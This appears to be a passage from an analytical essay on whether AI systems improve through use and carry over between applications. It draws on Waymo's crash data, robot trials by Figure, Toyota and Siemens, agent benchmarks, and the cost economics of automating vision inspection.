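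The model can't show that use makes products better, because Hagiu and Wright assume that it does, or at least that it never makes them worse. They are more cautious in *Is knowledge power?*, an article for business readers. It points out that a smart thermostat learns a household's habits quickly and then has little left to learn. It also notes that people once had to train speech recognition software to their own voices, while later systems needed little or no such training because developers had already trained them on existing databases of speech. Speech recognition improved a great deal, but much of the improvement came from better algorithms and pre-training rather than from customers' use of the products.

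The paper's account of rare cases is its most useful part for understanding driverless cars. A driver-assistance system needs a moderate amount of driving to become 90 per cent accurate, and far more to reach 99 per cent, let alone 99.99. The last fraction of a per cent would hardly matter for most products, but in a car it determines whether anyone can use the system without supervision. A company may therefore spend years on improvements that bring in almost no customers, then find that a small further improvement opens the whole market.

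### Fifteen years of driverless taxis

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and in 2016 the project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. In early 2023, about fourteen years after the project began, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles with nobody at the wheel, which included two collisions of the kind that drivers report to the police.

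Waymo's weekly rides then grew very fast for two years, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*). eWeek suggested that at this rate Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026. In February 2026 the figure was a little over 400,000 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), so the doubling time had lengthened to about fifteen months. Waymo has kept expanding, and by late October it operated in 15 US cities. It was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five cities within about a week, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

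California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record*, calculates from the state regulator's data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, up by half from a year earlier but only 8 per cent from April. Ridership dipped over the summer, around the time Waymo suspended freeway driving for more than two months.

Waymo's cars are much safer than the average human driver on the streets where they work. Waymo publishes a comparison for each injury type, based on crash reports that federal rules require it to file. Up to December 2025, its cars had been in 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.90 for human drivers in the same areas. The company adjusts the human figure for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for the roughly one in three injury crashes that people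 never report to the police.

Waymo makes this comparison itself and acknowledges that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists. The human figures leave out freeways, and analysts have objected that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Still, the human figure would have to be more than five times too high to cancel the advantage in injury crashes, and none of these objections suggests an error close to that size.

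The evidence that the cars have become safer through use is weaker. The table below combines Waymo's successive reports with the figures that eWeek and Quartz give for the same comparisons. Each row covers all driverless miles up to that point.

| Driverless miles so far | Fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers | Fewer crashes injuring pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| About 57 million | 85% | 92% |
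| 171 million (December 2025) | 92% | 92% |
| 220 million (March 2026) | 94% | 93% |
| 270 million (June 2026) | 95% | 93% |

The serious-injury figure has improved, but it is based on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three in the first 171 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 38. Crashes with any injury are much more common, and Waymo's advantage in these was 82 per cent in December 2025, in Waymo (2026)'s March figures and in Waymo's figures to June. Because these are running totals, a recent improvement might not show unless it was large. If the human rate stayed about the same, the advantage over the last 100 million miles must have been between 81 and 84 per cent.

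A steady rate doesn't necessarily mean no improvement, because Waymo was moving into new and sometimes harder territory. The rate may also have something like a floor. In the data to December 2025, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 44 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of the injury crashes that remained. Many were presumably the fault of the driver behind, and more training data would do little to prevent those.

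In California's figures for the third quarter of 2026, Hubbard found 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting even the lightest contact. This was the lowest rate in the seven quarters that the regulator has published in this form. Waymo's staff had to help a stopped car remotely 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. By these measures, the cars had become safer but still needed human help as often.

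### Why the last mistakes are the slowest to fix

By mid-2026 Waymo was driving about 50 million driverless miles a quarter in its main cities. A hazard that occurs once in a million miles would have appeared about once in all its driverless service up to early 2023. It now appears about fifty times a quarter, which gives engineers many examples to study. A hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles still appears only about twice a year. As engineers deal with the common hazards, rare ones cause a growing share of the remaining crashes, and the company needs much more driving to learn about each.

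It also takes longer to find out whether a change has worked. The 2025 figures imply that Waymo has three serious crashes in every 171 million miles. Suppose new software halved that rate. Waymo would need about 1.2 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. At 50 million miles a quarter, that would take six years. Detecting a second halving would take about twice as many miles.

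Waymo's engineers therefore try to learn from near misses and minor contacts instead of waiting for serious crashes. They also use simulation to create many variations of what the fleet encounters. If a cyclist swerves around an open car door in San Francisco, they can replay the scene thousands of times with a faster cyclist, a wetter road or a second car. It is hard to divide the credit between the fleet and the simulator, because the fleet supplied the original encounter but only simulation could turn it into enough examples to train on.

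Waymo's cars were good enough to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel before the driverless service had produced much data, so they must have reached that level mainly through supervised test drives, simulation and new model designs. Since then, driverless miles have grown enormously and the service has expanded widely, while its advantage in injury crashes has stayed roughly constant. Better data from the fleet may well have allowed Waymo to enter new cities without becoming more dangerous, but the crash figures cannot be used to measure how much that data contributed. To measure that, the company would have to train the same model with and without the data from recent customers and test both versions on the same roads.

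Customers have not yet paid for the improvement either. Hong reports that Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Its investors and lenders expect the loop to become profitable eventually, so the improvement depends on their patience as well as on the number of passengers. Waymo has also outlasted its rival Cruise, which lost its permission to run driverless cars in California in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian along the road. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service a year later. One severe failure can take a system off the road and cut off the data that might have improved it.

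### Robots and agents that learn on the job

Waymo's cars collect experience, send it to engineers and later receive a new version of the software. Some newer systems learn from their experience much more directly. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, described a method for training robots partly on their own work. The robots first learn from demonstrations by people, then attempt a task themselves, with a person taking over by remote control when something goes wrong. A second network learns to estimate how close the robot is to completing the task successfully, and training uses these estimates to favour actions that bring the robot closer to doing so.

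The company reported that on some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso drinks, the method more than doubled the work a robot completed in an hour and at least halved its failures. One robot made coffee for thirteen hours. This is good evidence that practice can improve a robot beyond what demonstrations alone can achieve. However, people still had to correct the robots and judge which attempts had succeeded, and further rounds of practice may bring smaller gains.

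The most systematic measurement of learning on the job is *EdgeBench* (2026), by the Seed research group at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. It tested five leading general models as agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out work over many steps. Between them, the agents faced 134 long tasks in scientific research, software engineering, optimisation, office work, mathematical proof and computer games. Human experts had needed an average of 57 hours per task. Agents had at least twelve hours, during which they could run their own tests and submit work to a hidden judge, which returned a score or comments.

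Averaged over all the tasks, scores followed an S-shaped curve very closely when the group plotted them against the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the highest score the agent can reach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β sets how sharply the score rises. Suppose S_max is 60, t_mid is two hours and β is 1. The agent scores 30 after two hours, 40 after four, 48 after eight and about 53 after sixteen. Each of these doublings adds less than the one before, just as each further batch of photographs improves the camera less. In the twelve-hour experiments, the first six and a half hours were enough to predict the average score over the remaining time to within a point.

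The curve would be less useful to a customer for a single job. On individual tasks, the agents sometimes made no progress for hours before a sudden breakthrough, and some later attempts were worse than earlier ones. The main curves also show the best score so far, which can't go down. That is reasonable for software, where an engineer can keep the best version, but a factory depends on how its system performs each day.

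*EdgeBench* also found that learning speed had roughly doubled every three months among leading models released since September 2025, though less than a year of releases allows for only about three doublings. The finding compares different models, each produced in a developer's laboratory. What an agent learns during twelve hours on one task does not by itself make it better for the next customer. If the rate continues, businesses will have agents that learn new work much faster, but the improvement will have come mainly from better general models and little from the businesses' own use.

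The results hardly apply to camera inspection. In the experiment, a judge assessed every submission, but the bracket factory has no such judge. ByteDance also left out tasks whose main difficulty was visual, because it wanted to test learning separately from visual ability.

### How installed systems age

A system that isn't retrained can get worse even though its parameters stay the same. The cause is usually distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a camera system that inspects brackets can start making mistakes after the factory changes its steel supplier or the lamp over the production line dims.

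Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how common this is. They trained four standard types of model on past data from 32 datasets in health care, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on progressively later data without retraining. Performance declined over time in 91 per cent of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. Abrupt failure is more dangerous for a business because a good recent record gives no warning of it. The models were mostly simple ones that predicted numbers, so the 91 per cent figure may not apply to the large networks in driverless cars, though those networks also face changing roads and traffic.

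Companies can monitor their systems and retrain them. This works well where the right answers arrive quickly, as in forecasting electricity demand, but the bracket factory may not notice for months that its camera has got worse. Either way, part of the data from use goes into keeping the system as good as it was, so a supplier that retrains its camera every six months may not be making it any better.

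Ageing also limits how much useful data a company can build up. Suppose the bracket factory labels 10,000 new photographs a month, and 5 per cent of its collection goes out of date every month. The useful part of the collection can never exceed 200,000 photographs, because at that size 10,000 go out of date each month, as many as the factory adds. The factory would be close to that limit in about five years. After that its camera would stop improving through use, even if the steel, the lamp and the inspectors gave it no error floor. Fifty factories that could pool their photographs would have a limit fifty times as high, but if a photograph from one factory is no use in another, each factory's limit stays at 200,000 however many customers the supplier signs up.

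## Whether progress in one application carries over to others

Pooling photographs helps when fifty factories make much the same bracket. The third premise is the broader claim that work on one application improves others, even when the task is different, so industry as a whole speeds up. Engineers do reuse earlier work, but the time they save depends on what they reuse, because a network design, a trained model and a camera each spare them a different part of the job.

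### Taking the camera to a second factory

Suppose the bracket supplier wins an order from a factory that casts brass valves. The valves are curved and shiny, and the defects are pinholes instead of scratches. The supplier can reuse its methods, such as the network design, the training procedure and the habit of holding back a test set, and so skip months of trying designs that don't work. But the methods contain nothing the network learned from brackets, so with methods alone the supplier would need another large collection of labelled photographs.

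A trained model can replace much of that collection. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured how much earlier training helped a robot pour water. Their system included a large vision network already trained on a broad range of images. When they trained it further on pouring demonstrations, the robot scored 0.90 out of 1. When the same network started from random parameters, the robot scored 0.03. When they kept the earlier training but froze the vision network's parameters, so that it could not adapt to the task, the robot scored 0.00. The robot needed both the general training and the adaptation. The valve factory could also start from a general vision model, but someone would still have to photograph and label valves.

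Tools and hardware also carry over, including cameras, chips, labelling software and programs that generate artificial training images. Siemens reported in October 2026 that preparing quality inspection for a new circuit board used to take several weeks because its teams had to wait for prototypes before they could train a vision system. They now train it on realistic images generated from a computer model of the board. Siemens, which sells such software, says this can cut engineering effort by up to 85 per cent, but it does not say how many faulty boards the inspection misses.

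At the valve factory, engineers would still have to position the lamp so that it doesn't glare off the brass, connect the camera to the machine that removes rejected parts, agree with the customer on how large a pinhole may be, and test the whole installation on the line. Suppose the bracket system took 20 weeks: six to settle on a design, six to collect and label photographs, and eight to install and test the equipment. For the valves, these stages might take one, two and seven weeks, so carry-over would halve the total to ten. But the third customer will probably wait ten weeks too, and a better general model that halved the labelling time would save only one more week. For each application to be quicker than the last, the shared parts have to keep improving, and eventually installation has to take less time too.

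### "The Bitter Lesson" and BloombergGPT

The debate over specialised and general systems predates today's general models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but as computing became much cheaper, simpler methods that could use more of it overtook these programs. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical learning displaced rules about vocal tracts and the edges of objects.

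The examples in Sutton's essay are good evidence that methods carry over from one application to another, but little evidence about whether trained models do. Search, and later learning by self-play, carried over from one game to another, while the game-playing systems themselves stayed specialised. The 1997 chess program, for example, could only play chess. People often cite the essay in favour of one general model over many specialised ones, but its examples don't support that. Sutton also accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, and his argument applies over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. A factory that plans to replace its inspection system in five years may therefore be right to build in knowledge such as which way up the valves arrive.

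BloombergGPT is a better historical test of specialised against general models. The financial data company Bloomberg trained this 50-billion-parameter language model on a mixture of financial and general text. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether high-quality financial data would produce better results on financial tasks. They compared the model with general models of the time, including one more than three times its size, on five public financial tasks and twelve of Bloomberg's own. Two months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) described BloombergGPT as significantly better than existing models on financial tasks, and left open how well the newest general models could do.

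On at least one well-known test, a specialist model did worse than a general one. ConvFinQA asks a series of connected questions about financial reports, and many of the questions require arithmetic. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025), BloombergGPT, the specialist, got 43 per cent of the answers exactly right. GPT-4 scored between 69 and 76 per cent without any training for the task, and people with no special expertise scored 47 per cent.

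This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialising, because GPT-4 also differed from BloombergGPT in scale, training methods and general data. If Bloomberg had been able to fine-tune GPT-4 on its own financial text, the result might have beaten both. The case does show a risk of training a specialist model from scratch. BloombergGPT's methods and scale stayed fixed once Bloomberg had built it, while general models kept improving.

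### Where specialised models still win

A fairer comparison measures one general model before and after training for a field. *FrontierMat* (2026) did this with difficult problems from materials research. An openly available general model with 35 billion parameters scored 36.7 per cent, and further training on materials science raised this to 55.4. That was effectively level with GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general model in the test, which scored 53.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 48.9 to 58.4). The adapted model shares the benchmark's name and seems to come from the same team, which may have helped it. Even so, the gain of nearly 19 points shows that training for a field can bring a modest model level with one of the strongest general models available.

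Small specialised models also have an advantage in speed. *Chinese-Jev* (2026) compared small models for quick decisions in Chinese with Jev, a larger general model that customers use over the internet. After training for particular fields, the specialists reached 92 per cent of Jev's average accuracy and typically took 15 milliseconds per decision. Jev took about 20 times as long as the small general version, but that includes network delay, so the models themselves may differ much less in speed.

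The specialists' confidence also matched their accuracy less closely. The average gap between the two was 12.1 per cent, compared with 5.6 for Jev. That is a serious weakness in office software that handles an invoice by itself when it is confident and passes the rest to a person. In one case from the same experiments, carry-over was harmful. Further training on general Chinese text lowered the small model's accuracy on finance from 38.3 to 35.4 per cent, and only training on finance itself corrected this.

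The cost advantage of specialist models depends on how a business uses them. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) compared Olava Extract, a small model trained to pull terms out of contracts, with three leading general models. Olava cost 1.8 cents per contract when it processed all 24 test contracts together, against 14.9 to 25.8 cents for the general models. Processing them one at a time raised its cost to 14.7 cents, almost the same as the cheapest general model, so most of the saving came from keeping a rented chip busy. A law firm would therefore save a lot of money when searching thousands of old contracts, but almost nothing if it handled three a day. Olava was also slower in the batch, taking over five minutes for an average contract, compared with about a minute and a half for the general models.

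*Exstill* (2026) reports larger savings, citing an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated that small models could handle 40 to 70 per cent of the calls to large models in three open agent systems. These are estimates, and the people who wrote *Exstill* design chips for running models and have an interest in the answer. The contract test at least supports the claim that smaller models can cut costs.

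General models' abilities carry over unevenly from one application to another. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 97.6 per cent of the best score on each of fourteen benchmarks. Choosing the best model for each benchmark would have added only 2.4 points, so on these tasks a model that was good at one thing tended to be good at the rest. But *EngiWorld* (2026) tested models from the same summer on professional engineering work and found much larger gaps between fields. In computer-aided design, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored 45.1. In computer-aided manufacturing, which includes planning how a machine tool will cut a part, no model scored above 12.5 and two scored zero. There were only 16 manufacturing tasks, and newer models have come out since, but a factory owner who relied on these models' design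 scores would have greatly overestimated their ability in manufacturing.

### Robots in unfamiliar places

Robots are a hard test of the third premise because useful data for them is much scarcer. Language model developers could draw on the web, but no comparable archive records how much force it takes to open a drawer. Someone usually has to guide a robot through each movement, which is slow and expensive. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reports that AI-powered robots still struggle with many simple tasks, such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables.

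A robot may face a new place, a new task or both, and these are separate tests. Lin and colleagues studied how robots perform in new places. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, mostly pouring water and positioning a computer mouse on its pad. They varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately, then tested the robots only in places or with objects absent from the training data.

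The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of different places and objects. More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With 32 places and a different object in each, about 50 demonstrations per place were enough. The team then tried the same method on folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people gathered the data for both tasks in one afternoon. Across eight unfamiliar places, the robots succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials with towels and 90 per cent with chargers, compared with 85 and 92.5 per cent on the two original tasks.

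Further improvement would require collecting much more data. For the computer mouse, 32 combinations of place and object gave a score of 0.93, and the team predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191. On these figures, halving the gap to a perfect score takes roughly four times as many combinations, a better rate than in any Baidu experiment except the one that allowed five guesses. The prediction is untested, and with only six points on each curve, the team could not tell whether there was an error floor. The score also gives partial credit, so 0.99 would not mean that 99 per cent of attempts succeeded.

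If the same holds for industrial cameras, the valve supplier would learn more about its next customer's factory from 50 photographs at each of 32 factories than from 1,600 at one. This would benefit suppliers with many different customers. But every robot in these experiments learned a single task, so while the results show carry-over between places and between objects, they are not evidence that learning one task, such as pouring water, helps a robot with another, such as folding towels.

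### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In the best-known recent trial, the American robot maker Figure tested Helix 2.5, the model that controls its humanoid robots, in 30 rented San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had never collected data. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. In results published in September 2026, they completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (ifanr 爱范儿, 2026). A version not trained on Index, Figure's collection of recorded human behaviour, completed 9 per cent.

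Figure reported all these results itself, but its rules were strict. Tencent Tech (腾讯科技) reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that a robot had to finish the whole task to succeed, and that a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. Tidying a room meant putting away all of its 13 to 15 toys. A robot that handled each toy correctly 96 per cent of the time would clear a room of 14 toys in about 56 per cent of attempts. Salvador (2026) points out in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the results still leave a large gap between demonstrations and dependable housework.

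The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new, but Figure had already trained the robots to tidy, fold and make beds using data from other places. The robot's body was the same throughout, although learning from Index still involves a transfer between bodies, because the recordings show people and the robot has to make the movements with its own arms and legs.

The comparison with 9 per cent probably makes Index look more valuable than it would against the usual alternative. Tencent Tech reports that the two versions had the same design and task data, so the comparison is a clean test of whether Index helps. But the version without Index started from random parameters, and Lin and colleagues had already found that a robot trained from scratch may hardly work at all. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from an existing general model of images and language. A version of Helix 2.5 that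 started the same way would have shown how much human recordings add to general training that anyone can already obtain. Ifanr reports a comparison closer to this one, in which Helix 2.5, with half as much task data, did as well in the 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had at a single site for which it had training data.

Index is growing at a rate few industrial firms could match. Figure says Index gains about 35 minutes of recordings every second, equivalent to recording 2,100 people around the clock. Figure has also committed $3.5 billion worth of computing to training Helix. If these investments pay off, robots in many industries could benefit from recordings made outside those industries.

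### Robots learning new tasks

The most careful evidence on new tasks comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025). The institute trained general robot models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of its own tasks, and compared them with models of the same type trained on only one task. Toyota built both kinds, but the people who ran the 1,800 trials on real robots did not know which model was in control, and the order was random.

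The advantage of general training was clearest on tasks it had not included. In one, a robot had to set a breakfast table. A single-task model trained on all the demonstrations never completed the task, while the general model, fine-tuned on 15 per cent of them, got significantly further through the steps. Across five complex tasks in simulation, fine-tuning a general model took less than 30 per cent of the data that a single-task model needed for similar performance.

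The Toyota team also varied the number of earlier tasks, which makes this the most direct test of the third premise. In simulation, it trained general models on a quarter, half or all of its own tasks, and another on all of them plus public data. It then fine-tuned each model on 15 per cent of the data for five new tasks, and performance on those tasks improved with every increase in the earlier training. The extra general training mattered less when the team had plenty of demonstrations of the new task, so carry-over helps most in applications with little data of their own.

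Without fine-tuning, the general model did much less well. The Toyota team tested it on real robots, under normal and altered conditions, using tasks from its training. In five of eight comparisons its results were not statistically different from the single-task model's, and in the other three they were worse. The team later found a processing error in the general training that may have worsened its results. Even after fine-tuning, the general model did substantially worse than the single-task model on one simulated task, where the robot never moved from its starting position in nearly half the attempts.

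A model has to be good as well as general. In June 2026 *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* compared several models on a cheap robot arm, with 20 trials of each of four tasks. The best overall was π0.5, a general model from Physical Intelligence. SmolVLA, a smaller general model, succeeded in 26 of its 80 trials (32.5 per cent), while a standard method for learning single tasks succeeded in 27 (33.75 per cent). The task mattered far more. Every model moved a pen successfully at least 70 per cent of the time, and none sorted objects by colour more than 10 per cent of the time.

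### Robots at work in a factory

Siemens has tested another company's general robot model, π0.5, on a real packaging job at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026, *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*). The robot has to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile, put it into a box beside the main product, and press everything down so that the lid can close. The engineers had less reason than the model's maker to exaggerate how well it worked.

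The engineers began in a mock-up of the work cell, where they recorded about 900 demonstrations while working out how the robot should do the job. A person would shake the bag to settle its contents, but the model had no memory of what it had just done, which made repeated movements hard. The engineers instead had the robot lift the bag and let gravity do some of the settling. They also printed special fingertips for the grippers, added lights, and built fixtures to hold the box and bin in place.

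Zhu and colleagues recorded another 2,535 demonstrations, around ten hours in all, in about two weeks at the factory. They started with easy piles of bags and made the piles harder as the robot improved, requiring a success rate of at least 70 per cent before each new stage. They also recorded 242 examples of how to recover from mistakes. The final success rate still "did not meet expectations". They do not give the rate, but their percentages for each type of failure in the last trial fit only 13 or 26 failures. The trial had at most 30 bags, so the robot failed on at least four in ten.

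In 65 per cent of failures, some of the bag's contents were still on top of the product. In 23 per cent, the robot had picked up more than one bag because it could not detect where one transparent bag ended and the next began. Many failures happened because the cameras had a poor view. A better general model can't recover what the cameras didn't capture, so the engineers would probably gain more here from moving a camera than from waiting for the next release. The valve supplier would also have to repeat this installation work.

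Simpler handling has gone better at the same factory. Siemens (2026) reported that a wheeled humanoid robot moved 60 containers an hour for human workers, with more than 90 per cent of its attempts succeeding. These are the company's own figures, from a two-week trial with two sizes of container. The robot was available for more than eight hours, but the longest continuous autonomous run Siemens mentions lasted just over 30 minutes. At that pace, a 90 per cent success rate would mean about six failures an hour, so someone would have to be nearby.

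A single model can also be much more reliable with easy objects than with awkward ones. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) reports a test in which one robot model picked up and placed objects successfully in 97 of 100 trials, but fitted a bag into a bin in only 8 of 20. The model's makers ran the test, and π0.5 did nearly as well, with 95 and 7 successes. Progress in picking up solid objects had evidently not made the models as reliable with soft ones, which are common in packaging and laundries.

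The main trials differ in what was new to the robot:

| Trial | Source of the figures | Task | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | University researchers | Already learned | New, with new objects | 85 to 92.5% success |
| Toyota Research Institute, breakfast table | Developer, in a blind test | New, then fine-tuned | Laboratory | Beat a single-task model with 15% of its data |
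| Helix 2.5 | Maker | Already learned | New, with new objects | 56%, against 9% without human recordings |
| Siemens packaging | Factory owner testing another firm's model | New, then fine-tuned | Factory, with two weeks of training there | Below expectations |
| Siemens containers | Companies involved | Prepared in advance | Factory, for two weeks | Over 90% success |

None of these trials shows a robot succeeding at a new task in a new place without training for that task. Siemens is still pursuing general robot models, however. In November 2026, *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels* (Daws, 2026) reported that the company was developing robots to unpack deliveries to factories.

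### Whether training for each task is still the reason

The results from Toyota and Figure support the third premise, but the benefit spreads differently than in the numbered argument, where progress on brackets would help with valves, and progress on valves would help with something else. In these experiments, a developer trains one large model on data from a very wide range of activities, and each application benefits from that model. An application therefore helps the others only if its data reaches the developer.

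If most gains come from general models, the forecast may be right about industry even though the original reason for it is wrong. A forecaster should then follow the budgets and priorities of the few developers who build those models, rather than count the teams working on each task and the data they have collected. Those developers could speed up a thousand applications at once, or slow them all down by concentrating on something else. A weakness in one of their models, such as difficulty with transparent plastic, would also affect every application that relied on it.

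Defenders of the original argument can reply that a fine-tuned general model is still a task-trained system in the relevant respect. Strong evidence supports this. Toyota's general model only matched or did worse than the specialists on real robots until the team fine-tuned it. Lin and colleagues' robot scored zero when its vision network could not adapt. Figure's robots had practised all three household tasks. In *FrontierMat*, training on materials science added nearly 19 points. A fine-tuned camera also fits the definition of a task-trained system, since it has been trained to do one defined job.

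The reply is right about what a working system needs, but finding the source of rapid improvement requires varying task data and general training separately. Figure kept the task data the same and changed the general training, and success rose from 9 to 56 per cent. The Toyota team did something similar in simulation and also found steady gains. When Lin and colleagues instead added demonstrations of the same task in the same places, the benefit soon ran out. In robotics, a machine seems to need training for the task to work at all, while broader training accounts for much of the recent improvement. In materials science, by contrast, the same general model improved a great deal from specialised training alone.

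The answer probably also depends on the size of the application. The Toyota team found that general training mattered less once the team had plenty of data for a task, and Google trained its hurricane model on decades of weather records without starting from a general model. Large applications with long records can still improve for the reason given in the original argument. A factory with a few hundred photographs of brass valves has to rely much more on models that others have already trained.

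## Whether new applications will keep being worth building

A factory with a few hundred photographs of brass valves can now fine-tune a general model to inspect them, but it still has to decide whether doing so is worth the cost. The fourth premise depends on decisions like this one. Many tasks take too little of workers' time to be worth automating, so forecasts of automation are much higher when they count everything a machine could learn than when they also account for cost.

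### Which tasks suit machine learning

*What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017), by Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, lists eight criteria for a task that suits machine learning. Some of them no longer apply as strictly because of general models developed since then.

| Criterion | Does bracket inspection meet it? | Have general models relaxed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs are well defined | Yes: a photograph goes in and a verdict comes out | Largely, since they accept loosely worded requests |
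| Large digital sets of examples exist or can be made | Only after a lot of labelling | Partly, since fine-tuning needs fewer examples |
| Goals are clear and feedback shows whether they were met | For false alarms, but less for missed scratches | Little |
| The task needs no long reasoning or broad background knowledge | Yes | Largely, above all in software and mathematics |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation of each decision | Usually | Partly, though the reasons a model gives may not be the real ones |
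| Some errors are tolerable | It depends on the customer | Little |
| The task does not change quickly | Yes, until the steel or the lamp changes | Partly, since retraining takes less data |
| The task needs no special dexterity or mobility | Yes, the camera only has to look | Partly, in trials with robots |

The criteria that used to rule out much office work and programming have relaxed the most. Factories have gained less because their difficulties more often involve errors, feedback and handling objects. Even the need for examples can persist. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a maker of industrial parts that wanted a system to identify its products from customers' photographs of broken ones. The developer of a general model is unlikely to have enough pictures of one firm's parts for the model to identify them all correctly.

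Automating a task can also be a poor investment even when the task meets all eight criteria. Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, who spend about 6 per cent of their time checking that ingredients are fresh. A camera that took over the checking would save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain.

### What a custom vision system costs

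Svanberg and colleagues repeated the bakery calculation for the whole US economy outside farming. They searched a government catalogue of occupations for tasks that a computer vision system might do, such as checking products for defects, and picked 414. They asked people familiar with each job how accurate the work had to be, then estimated the cost of a system that met that standard. Finally, they compared this cost with five years' pay for the same work at firms of different sizes.

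Their standard system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. With later payments discounted at 5 per cent a year, that comes to about $2.9 million over five years, so a firm has to save around $630,000 a year in pay to cover it. Data and computing are extra. High accuracy can be extremely expensive, because their formula for data implies an exponent of 0.12 on the learning curve, at which halving the error takes about 320 times as many examples.

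On these assumptions, firms would find it worthwhile to automate visual work that accounts for 23 per cent of the pay for such tasks. Visual tasks make up only 1.6 per cent of all pay, so this is about 0.4 per cent of the total. The team then changed the assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of pay for visual tasks worth automating |
|---|---|
| Standard case | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much to the firm as the worker's output | 30% |
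| Any one cost is much lower, such as engineering at a fifth of the standard figure | At most 33% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team does the engineering | 49% |
| One system does each task for the whole US economy | 88% |

Scale makes the largest difference. A firm with 5,000 employees, which is bigger than 99.9 per cent of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. Sharing one system among a group of similar businesses brings most of the gain that sharing it across the whole economy would. But a supplier has to persuade those businesses to buy, and some will refuse to share their data. The fourth premise therefore depends partly on the third, because a system that works in only one factory has to save that factory enough to cover its cost.

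The 23 per cent figure is fragile. The team took its engineering costs from one earlier case study, of a forecasting project that used no cameras, and applied them to every task. About 40 per cent of the tasks need more than 95 per cent accuracy, which is beyond the range of the data behind the cost formula. The 49 per cent figure is more persuasive, because half the work would still be left to people even under very generous assumptions. But it includes $122,840 a year for maintenance, more than three-quarters of the cost over five years. A factory that bought a finished product from a supplier with many customers would pay only a fraction of that.

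### Automating part of a task

*Beyond AI Exposure* considers only systems that completely replace a person at a task. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, let firms automate any share of a task and leave the rest to people. They estimate that firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11 per cent of the pay for visual tasks, mostly through partial automation. The two studies measure automation differently, so this figure does not show that automation has become less attractive since 2024. As in the earlier study, the share worth automating rises sharply when one system can serve the whole economy.

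Partial automation is often cheaper because the last few points of accuracy cost a lot. Suppose inspection costs the bracket factory $200,000 a year. A $50,000 system can handle the 80 per cent of brackets that are clearly sound or clearly scratched, and leave the doubtful ones to an inspector. A $500,000 system can handle 95 per cent. Over five years the cheaper system saves $800,000 in inspection costs and the more expensive one saves $950,000, so the factory would spend an extra $450,000 to save an extra $150,000.

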